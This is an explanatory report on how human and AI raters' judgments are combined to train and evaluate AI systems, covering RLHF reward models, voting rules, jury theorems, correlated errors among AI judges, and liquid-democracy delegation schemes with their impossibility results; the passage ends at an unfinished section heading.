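# Delegation chains and reputation graphs for combining human feedback on AI

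## How people's judgments of AI are combined today

Companies that build chatbots and other AI systems train and test them partly on human judgments. A person reads two answers to the same request and marks the better one, or reads a single answer and marks whether it is harmful. That person is called a rater, though the rater is now often another AI model instructed to judge. Raters disagree, so their judgments have to be combined by some rule. The usual rules are a majority vote, in which each rater counts once and the most common answer wins, and a statistical fit that averages over all raters. Voting theorists, economists and computer scientists have designed other rules that give some raters more weight. Several of these rely on trust between raters, and one lets a rater pass a vote to someone else, who may pass it on again. Whether such chains would make judgments of AI more accurate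 depends first on what the usual rules do well and where they fail.

### From comparisons to a trained model

Raters' judgments enter training mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons from raters and use them to fit a reward model, a second model that rates an answer to a request with one number. Finally, they adjust the language model by trial and error so that it writes answers with high scores. RLHF is now one of several training stages. For mathematics and code, developers also reward answers that a program can check, so human judgment matters most for qualities that no program can verify.

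The reward model usually rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a statistical survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give it in this form, where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of two answers:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a gap of 1 means that raters should prefer A about 73% of the time. To fit the model, a developer looks for the scores that make the recorded comparisons most probable on average, without accounting for who made each one. If 70 of 100 raters prefer A, the best-fitting gap is about 0.85, whichever 70 they are. Because each comparison counts equally, someone who labels a thousand pairs has a thousand times the influence of someone who labels one.

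Developers can also combine votes before they fit the reward model. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes a pipeline that first merges several raters' judgments of the same output, for instance by majority. This step loses information about how raters disagreed. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate chatbot answers on five-point scales, with about three people rating each answer. They found some disagreement in 85% of cases. They then trained models on the same ratings, processed in different ways. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity roughly 53% more than training on majority ratings did. Part of that gap may come from the amount of data, since keeping every rating leaves about three times as many labels.

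Developers screen and test raters before relying on them, which in effect gives those who fail a weight of zero. They usually count the remaining raters' judgments equally.

### The voting rule inside the fit

Averaging is a voting rule, and reasonable voting rules can produce different results from the same ballots. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should therefore choose their rule openly, using social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting. In their example, 23 voters rank three options. Four rank them A, B, C; four A, C, B; nine B, C, A; four C, A, B; and two C, B, A.

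| Rule | How it works | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Two points for a first place, one for a second | C |
| Instant runoff | Drop the option with the fewest first places and transfer its votes | A |
| Ranked pairs | Compare options two at a time; if the results form a circle, discard the narrowest | B |

A standard reward model is closest to the first row. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that when raters differ in ways that the model's inputs don't record, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers as a Borda count would, a result reviewed in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026). The ranking can therefore differ from what most people prefer. In the example, C wins the Borda count although B beats it head to head, 13 to 10. The equivalence with Borda depends on how the labels are collected. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites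 a later proof that RLHF respects pairwise majorities if a single rater labels each comparison.

Conitzer and colleagues expect an explicit rule to make the system fairer, improve the accuracy of feedback on factual questions, and lead more people to accept the result. Their simplest proposal has a small jury rank the answers to each request, applies a stated voting rule to the rankings, and fits the reward model to the outcome. The choice of rule also affects how easily a rater can manipulate the result. Suppose two raters give an answer 6 out of 10 and a third thinks it deserves 3. The third rater can lower the average from 5 to 4 by reporting 0 instead, but the median stays at 6.

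Voting theorists call counting everyone equally "anonymity", because exchanging two voters' ballots never changes the result. It is considered nearly essential in elections. Conitzer and colleagues leave open whether it suits AI feedback, where some raters have more experience and others echo their colleagues. They also briefly mention that people affected by an AI system might delegate their feedback rights to others, who could delegate in turn.

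### Why a majority can beat its members

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet published the classic argument that equal votes produce accurate results. It concerns questions with two possible answers, one of which is correct. The correct answer is the ground truth, whether or not anyone can check it, and a rater's competence is the probability of giving it. Condorcet's jury theorem, as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), assumes that all raters have the same competence, above one half, and that their successes and failures are independent. Independence means that learning that one rater got a question wrong doesn't change the probability that another did. Under these conditions, the majority of an odd-sized group becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and the probability approaches certainty.

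If three raters judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. With eleven such raters, this rises to about 75%, and with 101 it rises to about 98%.

Real raters differ in competence, and then counting them equally wastes information. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, give the best weights for independent raters of known competence $p$, when both answers are equally likely beforehand:

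$$w = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The rater votes for A with probability $p$ if A is correct and $1-p$ if B is correct. A vote for A therefore multiplies the odds in A's favour by $p/(1-p)$, and a vote for B divides them by the same amount. When votes are independent, these factors multiply, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum in which each rater's weight is $\log(p/(1-p))$. So the group should choose the answer with the larger total weight. A rater who is right half the time gets no weight, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so their vote counts toward the opposite answer.

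In Shapley and Grofman's main example, five raters have competences of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. Following one of the best raters gives 90% accuracy. A majority vote of all five gives 87.7%, so giving the three weaker raters an equal vote lowers accuracy. Weighting each rater's vote by the log-odds of their competence gives 92.7%. Each strong rater then has about 5.4 times the weight of a weak one. The two strong raters decide whenever they agree, and the other three break ties between them.

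Sometimes the best rule is to follow a single rater. With competences of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, the third rater outweighs the other two together, and following that rater alone gives 70% accuracy, against 67% for a majority vote. If the first rater's competence rises to 0.65, a majority vote becomes optimal, with about 72% accuracy. Any scheme that moves votes toward better raters can therefore raise or lower accuracy, depending on small differences in competence.

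The developer doesn't know in advance how competent each rater is. Berend and Kontorovich, who studied the same weighted rule as a problem in statistical learning, consider the case where competence must be estimated from data. The direct way to do this is to test raters on questions with known answers. Shapley and Grofman also suggest a method for when there is no track record, in which the experts evaluate one another's competence and those evaluations are combined by repeated calculation.

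### Shared errors

Both results require independence, which raters can lack even if they never speak to one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry traces the problem to common causes. Two people who read the same misleading report, or learned the same misconception, will tend to err on the same questions, even if they vote by secret ballot.

Suppose that on 80% of questions each rater has a 70% chance of being right, and on the other 20% something misleads everyone and the chance drops to 30%. The majority of a very large group will be right on about 80% of questions, because it is almost always right on the first kind and almost always wrong on the second, where adding raters only makes the wrong majority bigger. The average chance of being right is 62%. If raters had that chance on every question, Condorcet's theorem implies that a large enough group would almost always be right.

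The log-odds weights fail for a related reason. They count the same evidence more than once. If three raters of competence 0.6 always vote alike because they use the same source, and a fourth, independent rater has competence 0.7, the three have a combined weight of 1.22 against the fourth's 0.85. The three always win, so the group is right 60% of the time, when following the fourth would make it right 70% of the time. Shapley and Grofman's remedy is to sort raters into blocs whose errors are correlated, let each bloc settle on one answer, and weight the blocs, which requires knowing which raters belong together.

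AI raters provide the clearest measurements, since researchers can put the same questions to many models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared ten AI judges, built from five openly available models with two prompts each, against trusted labels for which of two answers is better. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. They convert this into an effective number of independent judges, $n/(1+(n-1)\bar\rho)$, where $n$ is the number of judges and $\bar\rho$ the average correlation. Ten judges come to about 3.5. If the correlation stayed the same, no number of extra judges would take the figure past five. (It measures how much statistical information the votes hold and does not by itself predict how accurate a majority will be.)

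Stronger judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91 to 93% of 400 test pairs, with an error correlation of 0.56. Their majority vote was right on 93.3% of the pairs, while three equally accurate judges with independent errors would reach about 98%. On a second set of comparisons, about safety, their majority vote was right 68% of the time, below their individual average of 71%. A more diverse panel of six leading models and five weaker ones did better than these three judges on the safety set (71.3%) but worse on the first set (91.5%).

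*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that more accurate models share more errors, and that models from the same developer share more errors than models from different developers. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference between same-developer and different-developer models among the leading models they tested, so using judges from several companies may protect against shared errors less than it seems to.

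*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same pattern in law. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but when models erred, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The paper concludes that no rule that works without known answers can recover what the models collectively know. This is a strong claim, and some methods for combining judgments were designed to do what it says is impossible.

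### What a rater is for

All of this assumes that a rater's judgment can be right or wrong. Coyne distinguishes three roles a rater can have, and accuracy means something different in each.

In the first role, which Coyne calls extension, raters judge as the designers would if they had the time. Coyne's example is InstructGPT, an early RLHF model from OpenAI. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences. The designers may freely overrule these raters. Raters are accurate when they agree with the designers, who can check this by labelling some items themselves.

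Raters in the second role give evidence of a fact that does not depend on them, such as whether an answer states the correct dose of a medicine, or what share of a community finds an expression offensive. Expertise matters when judging the dose, and a majority verdict makes sense. For the community's view, the raters should resemble the community, and the developer should keep the percentages because the goal is to measure the spread of opinion.

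The third role is authority, in which raters settle a question because of who they are, much as a legislature does. Coyne assigns to this role the question of whether a chatbot should take a stance on a political controversy or decline to answer. The raters' authority comes from being a random or representative sample of the public, and from the developer agreeing to be bound by their decisions. Those decisions can't be inaccurate, because there is no independent standard to measure them against.

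Delegation therefore means different things for different kinds of question. A rater who delegates a question about a drug dose is judging that someone else is more likely to know the answer, and ground truth can in principle show whether the rater was right. Members of the public who delegate a vote about political speech are choosing a representative. That arrangement should be judged by whether they consented, whether they can take the vote back, and whether a few delegates end up deciding for everyone. Delegation may even weaken the authority that Coyne describes, because delegates whom raters pick are no longer a random sample, so their authority would have to rest on having been chosen.

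### Four kinds of extra information

An ordinary pipeline records each rater's answer and little else, which leaves it no basis for unequal weights or for spotting a shared mistake. Four mechanisms each add one more kind of information:

- Liquid democracy, in which a rater may hand their vote to another rater, records whom I trust to answer in my place.
- Trust scores such as PageRank and EigenTrust use the whole record of who trusts whom, and count an endorsement for more when it comes from someone whom others trust.
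- Peer prediction scores raters by how their answers correlate with other raters' answers, without knowing the ground truth.
- The surprisingly popular method asks what I expect others to say, and picks the answer that turns out to be more common than people predicted.

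## How a vote travels along a chain of delegations

The idea of liquid democracy, in which people can pass on their votes, took more than a century to develop. In 1884 Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, proposed letting candidates for Parliament transfer votes they had received to other candidates. *The Origins of Liquid Democracy* (Behrens, 2017) quotes his argument that an elector who trusts someone enough to send them to Parliament should also trust them to pass on a vote. Under Dodgson's proposal, voters still only elected people and did not decide issues themselves.

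James C. Miller proposed in 1969 that citizens vote on each issue from a computer at home, or give their vote to a proxy of their choice and take it back whenever they liked. Behrens finds nothing in Miller about a proxy naming a further proxy. The computer scientist Bryan Ford added that step in 2002, under the name "delegative democracy". The origin of the current name, "liquid democracy", is uncertain, but *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice* (Ford, 2020) traces its first recorded use to someone called "sayke" on a long-defunct wiki. In 2009 Behrens and three colleagues presented LiquidFeedback, a program that organisations use to develop and vote on proposals. Several of the mathematical models below follow its design.

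### Following the delegations

On each question, a rater answers, names a delegate, or does neither. For each rater, the software follows the delegations from one person to the next until it reaches someone who answered. That person is the final voter, who casts their own vote and every vote that reached them. If the path ends at someone who neither answered nor delegated, or returns to an earlier rater, the software discards the vote.

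Suppose seven raters compare two answers written by a chatbot:

| Rater | What they do | Where the vote ends |
|---|---|---|
| A | Delegates to B | C, through B |
| B | Delegates to C | C |
| C | Answers | C |
| D | Delegates to C | C |
| E | Answers | E |
| F | Delegates to G | Nowhere |
| G | Delegates to F | Nowhere |

C casts four votes and E casts one. F and G have delegated to each other, so their two votes never reach anyone who answered. If C and E disagree, C wins by four to one, and the group is then exactly as accurate as C.

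An absent delegate can do more damage than a cycle. If C had gone home without answering, the votes of A, B, C and D would not have been counted, and E would have decided for all seven people.

### Giving the vote back

The simplest fix is to return a lost vote to its owner. The software could tell F and G that their delegations never reach a rater who answered, and ask them to answer themselves. Or it could ask every rater in advance for a backup answer to use if the delegation fails. Brill, Delemazure and colleagues (2022), in *Liquid Democracy with Ranked Delegations*, call this a rather demanding assumption. People delegate partly to avoid studying a question, and a backup answer makes them study it anyway. It also brings in the judgment of raters who thought someone else would do better.

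LiquidFeedback avoids most of the problem by applying a delegation only when the person who made it doesn't vote. If only F votes, F's delegation to G is suspended and G's vote goes to F. If both vote, each casts their own. The cycle therefore loses votes only when nobody in it votes.

*Cycles in Liquid Democracy* (Brill, Colley and colleagues, 2026) models these default delegations. In one example, two people who delegate to each other vote in 30% and 10% of elections. Without delegates, their votes would go unused 70% and 90% of the time. With each other as defaults, their votes go unused only when neither person votes, in 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% of elections.

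People therefore have a reason to form cycles on purpose. Suppose F names G as a default and G names nobody. F evidently prefers being represented by G to losing the vote. If G would likewise rather be represented by F than lose the vote, G gains by naming F in return, which closes a cycle. Brill, Colley and colleagues prove a general version. They assume that whenever one person accepts another as a delegate, the other accepts them too, and that everyone votes sometimes but not always. Under these assumptions, whenever no one can gain by changing delegate, each connected group of two or more people contains exactly one cycle.

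In the paper's model, voters sit at points on a line and want a representative with similar views. Mutual acceptance makes sense in that setting but is less plausible for questions of fact. If G knows more about drug doses than F does, F may be happy for G to answer, while G would rather lose the vote than let F cast it. Without mutual acceptance the proof no longer applies, and the paper gives a two-person example in which no cycle forms.

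One drawback of default delegation is that a rater's weight on a question depends on who else answered it, so raters don't know in advance how many votes they will cast. The method works best for a long stream of questions that people answer now and then. If all seven raters see a question once and F and G both skip it, their votes drop out as before.

### Ranked backups and the choice between paths

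Another fix is to ask each rater to rank several delegates. If the first choice doesn't lead to a final voter, the software tries the second. *Anonymous and Copy-Robust Delegations for Liquid Democracy* (Utke and Schmidt-Kraepelin, 2024) cites simulations in which one or two backups per voter saved almost every vote. A rater's vote is still lost if none of their paths leads to a final voter.

With backups, a vote may have several paths to follow. Suppose F's first choice is G and second choice is E, while G's second choice is C. F's vote could go straight to E, or to G and then to C. The system needs a rule for choosing between paths, and Brill, Delemazure and colleagues compared six. In one example, they describe a voter's possible paths by the rank of each link, with 1 for a first choice, 2 for a second, and so on.

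| Rule | Path it chooses | Ranks along that path |
|---|---|---|
| Depth-first | Best first link, then best second link, and so on | 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 4 |
| Breadth-first | Fewest links | 1, 1, 3 |
| MinSum | Lowest total of ranks | 1, 1, 1, 2 |
| Leximax | Mildest worst link | 1, 1, 1, 2 |

(The breadth-first path also has a total of 5. MinSum breaks the tie at the third link, where a first choice beats a third choice.)

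A short path keeps the vote close to people its owner knows, while highly ranked links keep it with the people each rater along the way trusts most. In simulated networks of 1,000 people, a fifth of whom voted, breadth-first paths averaged 1.4 links, but the worst link used was typically somebody's tenth choice. Depth-first paths averaged 5 links, and the longest had about 23. They also concentrated votes more, with the heaviest final voter holding about 7% of the total, against 2% under breadth-first. MinSum did well on most measures. Its paths averaged 1.9 links, its worst link was about a fifth choice, and its heaviest voter held 2% of the total.

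Depth-first can also separate votes that meet at the same rater. In the seven-rater example, it sends F's vote through G to C, but sends G's own vote through F to E. F can't tell G that G's vote went where F's own did, which makes it hard to hold anyone to account. A rule is called confluent if votes that meet at a rater always continue together. Breadth-first, MinSum and Leximax are confluent.

Under depth-first, receiving a delegation can reduce a voter's share of the votes. C has five of the seven votes (71%). If F withdrew from the question, G's vote would go to C, giving C five of six (83%). F's vote goes to C, but F's delegation also opens a route that carries G's vote to E. Behrens warns of "negative voting weight" in some of the extensions that Ford proposed for delegation. Brill, Delemazure and colleagues proved that confluent rules that rank paths in this way never penalise a final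 voter for receiving a delegation.

### What copy-robustness requires

Suppose G has delegated to C, but then privately asks C for the answer and enters it as G's own. The group has gained no new judgment, so the combined weight of C and G should not change. A rule with this property is called copy-robust.

The breadth-first rule fails the test. At the start, it sends F's vote to E and G's to C, each in one step, so C has five votes and E has two. When G copies C's answer, G becomes a final voter one link from F. G is also F's first choice, so F's vote moves from E to G. C and G together now have six votes, and E has one. A private message has thus moved one vote from E to C's answer. In a system that collects judgments of AI, it would also add a false record, since G's copied answer looks like independent agreement with C.

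Brill, Delemazure and colleagues prove that no rule that compares paths only by their ranks can be both confluent and copy-robust. Their way around this, called Borda branching, chooses all the links at once. It gives each delegating rater one outgoing link, allows no cycles, and makes the total of all the ranks as small as possible. For F and G there are three options:

- F delegates to G and G to C, for a total of 1 + 2 = 3.
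- G delegates to F and F to E, also for a total of 3.
- F delegates to E and G to C, for a total of 4.

Under the first option, C has six votes. If G copies C's answer, F's vote stops at G, but C and G together still have six votes, so copying adds none.

But the first two options are tied, and one gives C six votes and E one, while the other gives C four and E three. If C and E had equally many followers, the pattern of delegations would not favour either, and the software would need something like a priority list of names to break the tie. The rule would then no longer be anonymous, because the result would depend on the voters' identities. Borda branching also produced long paths in the simulations (4.5 links on average) and the heaviest final voters, with about 8% of the total.

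Utke and Schmidt-Kraepelin show that some such trade-off is unavoidable. Using a slightly stronger form of copy-robustness, they prove that no rule that keeps each vote whole can be confluent, anonymous and copy-robust. Their proof starts from the same pattern as F and G. Because the two positions mirror each other, an anonymous and confluent rule has to send F's vote to E and G's to C. If G then starts to vote, copy-robustness requires F's vote to stay with E. But the resulting graph, in which F chooses between two people who are voting, could also have arisen from a different starting point, where E stopped delegating. The same reasoning then requires F's vote to go to G, which is impossible if the whole vote must also go to E.

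### Splitting a vote

Fractional delegation lets a rater split one vote among several people. In the most direct version, raters choose the shares themselves. Suppose F gives half to G and half to E, while G gives 80% to F and 20% to C. Part of each vote still circulates between F and G, but some of it goes to E or C on every pass.

We can find where a vote ends up by modeling its path as a random walk. At F, the walker moves to G or E with equal probability. At G, it moves to F with probability 0.8 and to C with probability 0.2. It stops when it reaches C or E, who cast votes. This process is an absorbing Markov chain, and the voters where it stops are its absorbing states. The share of F's vote that E casts equals the probability that a walk from F ends at E.

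Call that probability $x$, and let $y$ be the same probability for a walk from G. From F, the walk reaches E at once half the time and moves to G the other half. From G, it can reach E only by going back to F. So

$$x = 0.5 + 0.5y, \qquad y = 0.8x$$

Substituting the second equation into the first gives $x = 0.5 + 0.4x$, so $x = 5/6$ and $y = 2/3$. E casts five-sixths of F's vote and two-thirds of G's, and C casts the rest. With the votes they already had, E has 2.5 and C has 4.5, for a total of seven votes.

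For larger groups, the same calculation uses two matrices. $Q$ holds the shares that delegating raters give one another, and $R$ the shares they give to final voters. The rows below belong to F and G, and the columns of $R$ to C and E:

$$Q=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.5\\0.8&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad R=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.5\\0.2&0\end{pmatrix}$$

A vote can arrive after one step ($R$), after two ($QR$), after three ($Q^2R$), and so on. These add up to

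$$(I-Q)^{-1}R=\frac{1}{0.6}\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5\\0.8&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&0.5\\0.2&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1/6&5/6\\1/3&2/3\end{pmatrix}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If F and G gave each other their entire votes, the 0.6 would become zero and the inverse would not exist. The walk would never end, and both votes would be lost.

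If any share of the vote is delegated outside the cycle, the vote no longer circulates forever, but very small shares can then decide where all of it goes. If F gives 99% to G and 1% to E, while G gives 97% to F and 3% to C, about three-quarters of F's vote ends up with C. Few people filling in a delegation form would think hard about the difference between 1% and 3%.

Sakai, Atchade-Adelomou and colleagues (2025), in *Propagational Proxy Voting*, extend this model so that a person can also give part of a vote directly to an option. A rater who leans towards one answer might put 60% on it and pass 40% to a colleague. The absorbing states are now the options, so people don't need to be divided into voters and delegators. Groups of people or options can also receive shares. Their matrix lists each person's shares in a column, and they find the result by squaring it repeatedly. Ten squarings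 follow every route of up to 1,024 steps. They tried the system with 69 students on a budget allocation question.

Utke and Schmidt-Kraepelin instead derive the shares from ranked lists. In their random walk rule, the walker nearly always takes a rater's first choice and very rarely a lower one, and the shares are the limit as the chance of taking a lower choice approaches zero. A walker caught between F and G moves back and forth for a long time, then leaves through one of their second choices, with either equally likely. Each vote therefore splits evenly between C and E, giving C five votes and E two. They prove that the rule's shares always match the average over all the tied Borda branchings, and that the rule satisfies fractional versions of confluence, anonymity and copy-robustness.

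Under the fractional version of copy-robustness, a rater can still raise an answer's vote total by copying it. The property fixes only the combined weight of a rater and everyone who represented them. G's representatives, C and E, held all seven votes between them, so the combined weight stays at seven whatever G does. But if G enters C's answer, F's whole vote follows G, and that answer rises from five votes to six.

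Splitting a vote among delegates also weakens accountability. A rater whose vote is spread over a dozen strangers has no one person to question about a bad judgment. That was one argument for giving each delegator a single representative.

### How much weight a long chain carries

When delegates can pass votes onward, votes can pile up at the end of a chain. If ten thousand people each delegated to the next, the last would vote on behalf of them all. Grossi and Nitsche (2026), in *Delegations as Adaptive Representation Patterns*, argue that default delegations largely prevent this, because anyone along the chain who votes keeps the votes that have reached them.

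Suppose each person votes with probability $p$, independently of the others. A vote that starts $d$ steps from the end arrives only if its owner and everyone in between fail to vote, which has probability $(1-p)^d$. When the last person does vote, the expected number of votes they cast is therefore

$$1+(1-p)+(1-p)^2+\dots=\frac{1}{p}$$

for a very long chain. If everyone votes half the time, the last person casts two votes on average, however many people stand behind them. At 10% the figure is ten votes, and at 1% it is a hundred. Direct delegations behave quite differently. If 10,000 people delegate straight to one person and each votes half the time, that person expects to cast 5,001 votes.

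Grossi and Nitsche conclude that limiting chain length could backfire, since people would then delegate directly to prominent people. Nitsche is one of LiquidFeedback's developers, and the model follows that software. *Power in Liquid Democracy* (Grossi, Nitsche and colleagues, 2026) shows that expected weight matches an existing measure of importance in networks. That measure resembles PageRank but counts a vote only the first time it reaches someone, so a cycle can't inflate anyone's score by sending the same votes round again.

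The limit of $1/p$ holds for a single line of people, but real delegations branch. Suppose each person votes 30% of the time and is the default for two others. There are $2^d$ people at distance $d$ from the root, and each of their votes reaches the root with probability $0.7^d$, so each level adds 1.4 times as many votes as the one before. After ten levels, the person at the root expects to cast about 99 votes, and the number keeps growing with depth.

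The calculation also assumes that people who delegate sometimes vote themselves. In the basic algorithm they never do, so the last person in a chain of ten thousand casts all ten thousand votes. Even with default delegations, $1/p$ is an average over many questions. On a hard question that almost everyone skips, the few who answer will hold far more votes than their average, and mistakes may matter most on those questions.

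### Delegating by topic

Someone who is good at checking code may know little about medicine, so most practical systems let people choose different delegates for different subjects. In LiquidFeedback, a member can name a default delegate for everything, another for a policy area, and another for a single issue, and the most specific one applies. The software then builds a separate delegation graph for each question and resolves it as before. A rater could send medical questions to a nurse, programming questions to an engineer, and the rest to a default delegate.

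Somebody has to define the topics, and a question about hospital software may fall under two of them. Naming more delegates also takes more effort, which delegation was meant to save. Grossi, Nitsche and Papasotiropoulos (2026) report in *Modeling Liquid Democracy*, a survey of the mathematical research, that theorists have hardly studied these layered delegations, although organisations already use them.

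Separate delegations can also contradict one another when the questions are linked. The survey describes a 2018 model by Brill and Talmon in which people rank several options and may delegate each comparison between two options to a different person. Suppose a rater must rank three chatbot answers, X, Y and Z. The rater prefers X to Y, delegates the comparison of Y and Z to one colleague, and delegates that of Z and X to another. The first colleague ranks the answers Y, Z, X, so Y beats Z. The second ranks them Z, X, Y, so Z beats X. Each colleague's ranking is consistent, but the rater's ballot now has X beating Y, Y beating Z, and Z beating X.

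A reward model's scores cannot represent a circular preference among X, Y and Z, because three numbers cannot each be larger than the next all the way round. If these three comparisons were the only data, the Bradley-Terry fit would give X, Y and Z equal scores, the same result as if raters had no preferences.

Yes-or-no judgments can clash in the same way. Suppose an answer is acceptable if and only if it is both accurate and harmless. A rater who delegates the three judgments to three different people could end up on record as saying that an answer is accurate, harmless and unacceptable. Sending linked questions to the same final voter avoids this if that person is consistent, but the rater can then no longer choose a specialist for each question. The software could instead detect the contradiction and change one of the judgments, but the rater's ballot would then contain a judgment that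 neither the rater nor any delegate made.

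## When delegation makes a group more accurate, and when less

Delegation can make a group less accurate even if every vote reaches a final voter and raters delegate only to people who really are better judges. In the two examples below, raters err independently. Delegation makes the group more accurate in one and less accurate in the other.

In a group of five, one rater is right 90% of the time and the other four are each right 60% of the time. If all five vote, the majority is right when the best rater and at least two others are right (0.9 × 0.821), or when the best rater is wrong but at least three others are right (0.1 × 0.475). The total is about 79%. If the four delegate to the best rater instead, the group is right 90% of the time. With the other four at 60%, delegating beats voting as long as the delegate is right more than about 73% of the time.

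In the second group, a hundred raters are right 60% of the time and one is right 75% of the time. Their majority is right about 98% of the time. If the hundred all delegate to the best rater, the group is right only 75% of the time, because it has lost a hundred independent judgments. Each of the hundred still made a reasonable choice, since the answer cast in their name is now right 75% of the time instead of 60%.

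| Raters who delegate to the best one | Expected correct votes, out of 101 | Standard deviation | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.8 | 4.9 | 98% |
| 10 | 62.3 | 6.7 | 94% |
| 20 | 63.8 | 10.1 | 82% |
| 100 | 75.8 | 43.7 | 75% |

Each delegation replaces a vote that is correct 60% of the time with one that is correct 75% of the time, so the expected number of correct votes rises. But the best rater's votes are either all correct or all wrong, so the total also varies more. With 20 delegations, a mistake by the best rater puts 21 votes on the wrong side. The group is then right only if at least 51 of the other 80 raters vote correctly, which happens 28% of the time.

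### The impossibility theorem

In *Liquid Democracy: An Algorithmic Perspective*, first published in 2018, Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia asked whether any delegation rule could prevent such losses and still be useful. They place raters in a network of acquaintances. A delegation mechanism is a rule that determines, possibly with some randomness, whether each rater votes or delegates, and to whom. It is local if each rater's decision depends only on that rater's acquaintances. Raters know which acquaintances are more competent than they are by some minimum margin, but they don't know how competent anyone is.

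The gain from a mechanism is the probability that the group is right with delegation, minus the probability that it is right when everyone votes. Chatterjee, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *When is Liquid Democracy Possible?*, state the two requirements that Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia set:

- **Do no harm:** for any tolerance, however small, the loss stays below it in every network above some size.
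- **Positive gain:** there is some fixed amount such that, at every large enough size, at least one network gains more than that.

A rule under which nobody delegates satisfies the first requirement but not the second. The theorem is that no local mechanism satisfies both requirements on all networks.

Chatterjee and colleagues illustrate the problem with a star-shaped network, in which many outer raters each know only the rater at the centre. The outer raters are right two-thirds of the time and the central rater is right 80% of the time. As the network grows, direct voting becomes almost certain to give the right answer. If the outer raters delegate to the central rater, the group is right 80% of the time, however large it is.

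In some stars, the outer raters should delegate rather than vote directly. If each were right only 45% of the time, a majority vote among many of them would almost always be wrong, and delegating would raise accuracy from nearly zero to 80%. An outer rater can't tell whether they are in a star like this or one where voting directly works better, because in both the only rater they know is more accurate than they are.

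As a compromise, each outer rater could delegate with a probability of 15%. This works in both stars but fails in a third, where the outer raters are right 55% of the time. Whenever the centre of that star is wrong, only 0.85 × 0.55 = 47% of the votes are correct, so the group is right 80% of the time, while direct voting would almost certainly have succeeded. Any other fixed probability fails in the same way when the outer raters' accuracy is close enough to 50%. The raters can't lower the probability as the star grows, because each still knows only one person.

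### When a worse delegate is the better choice

Caragiannis and Micha (2019), in *A Contribution to the Critique of Liquid Democracy*, question whether people would delegate to better judges. A rater who is right 10% of the time is in effect 90% confident of the wrong answer. To that rater, someone who is right 70% of the time seems badly misinformed. In their version of the model, raters who are usually right delegate to people who are right more often, but raters who are usually wrong delegate to people who are wrong more often.

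They prove that any local mechanism can still do badly, using a network with an expert, followers who can delegate only to the expert, and partisans who have no links to the others and always vote the same way. Suppose there are 100 followers who are right 55% of the time, and an expert who is right 60% of the time. The partisans can create two situations:

- They lean so far towards the wrong answer that the correct one needs all 101 remaining votes. If everyone follows the expert, the group is right 60% of the time. If everyone votes, it almost never is.
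- They lean towards the correct answer, which needs only 40 of the 101 votes. Direct voting is then almost always right, while following the expert still gives 60%.

The followers can't see the partisans, so they must delegate with the same probability in both situations. If that probability is below one half, more than 50 of them will usually vote in the first situation, and they will almost never all be right. If it is one half or more, the group decides wrongly in the second situation nearly every time the expert is wrong. Either way, the mechanism falls at least about 40 percentage points behind the better of two very simple policies. In the general theorem, the shortfall can approach 50 points. This is a demanding comparison, because choosing the better policy requires knowing how the partisans will vote.

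Caragiannis and Micha also show that delegating to a less competent person can make a group more accurate. Suppose 100 isolated raters are always wrong, and 101 others form a star in which the outer raters are right 99% of the time and the centre is right 98% of the time. The correct answer wins a majority only if it gets all 101 votes from the star. If everyone votes directly, this happens about 36% of the time. If the outer raters delegate to the centre, the group is right 98% of the time.

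Caragiannis and Micha give a less extreme example with five voters, two of whom delegate. If both choose the most competent delegate, that person holds three of the five votes and the group is right 70% of the time. If they choose different delegates, the group is right 85% of the time. Caragiannis and Micha also prove that finding the best set of delegations, or even one close to it, is computationally hard in general. They doubt that voters acting on their own will find such a set if a central planner cannot.

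Butterworth and Booth (2023), in *A Contribution to the Defense of Liquid Democracy*, reply that a group doesn't need the best delegations, only good enough ones. They expect harmful patterns to be rare in a much larger network, where limits on weight and Condorcet's theorem would make the result safe. They also think people delegate out of trust, usually before they have an opinion on the question. A mathematics student with the wrong answer in mind may still defer to a professor. They estimate from German Pirate Party data that about 90% of votes in a mature system would be delegated, nearly all of them in advance.

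The argument about trust is convincing for questions whose answers come out later. It depends on voters learning from past results which experts deserve trust, and raters can't do that if nobody ever checks the ground truth. The appeal to Condorcet's theorem also depends on final voters erring independently and being right more than half the time on average.

### How much weight is too much

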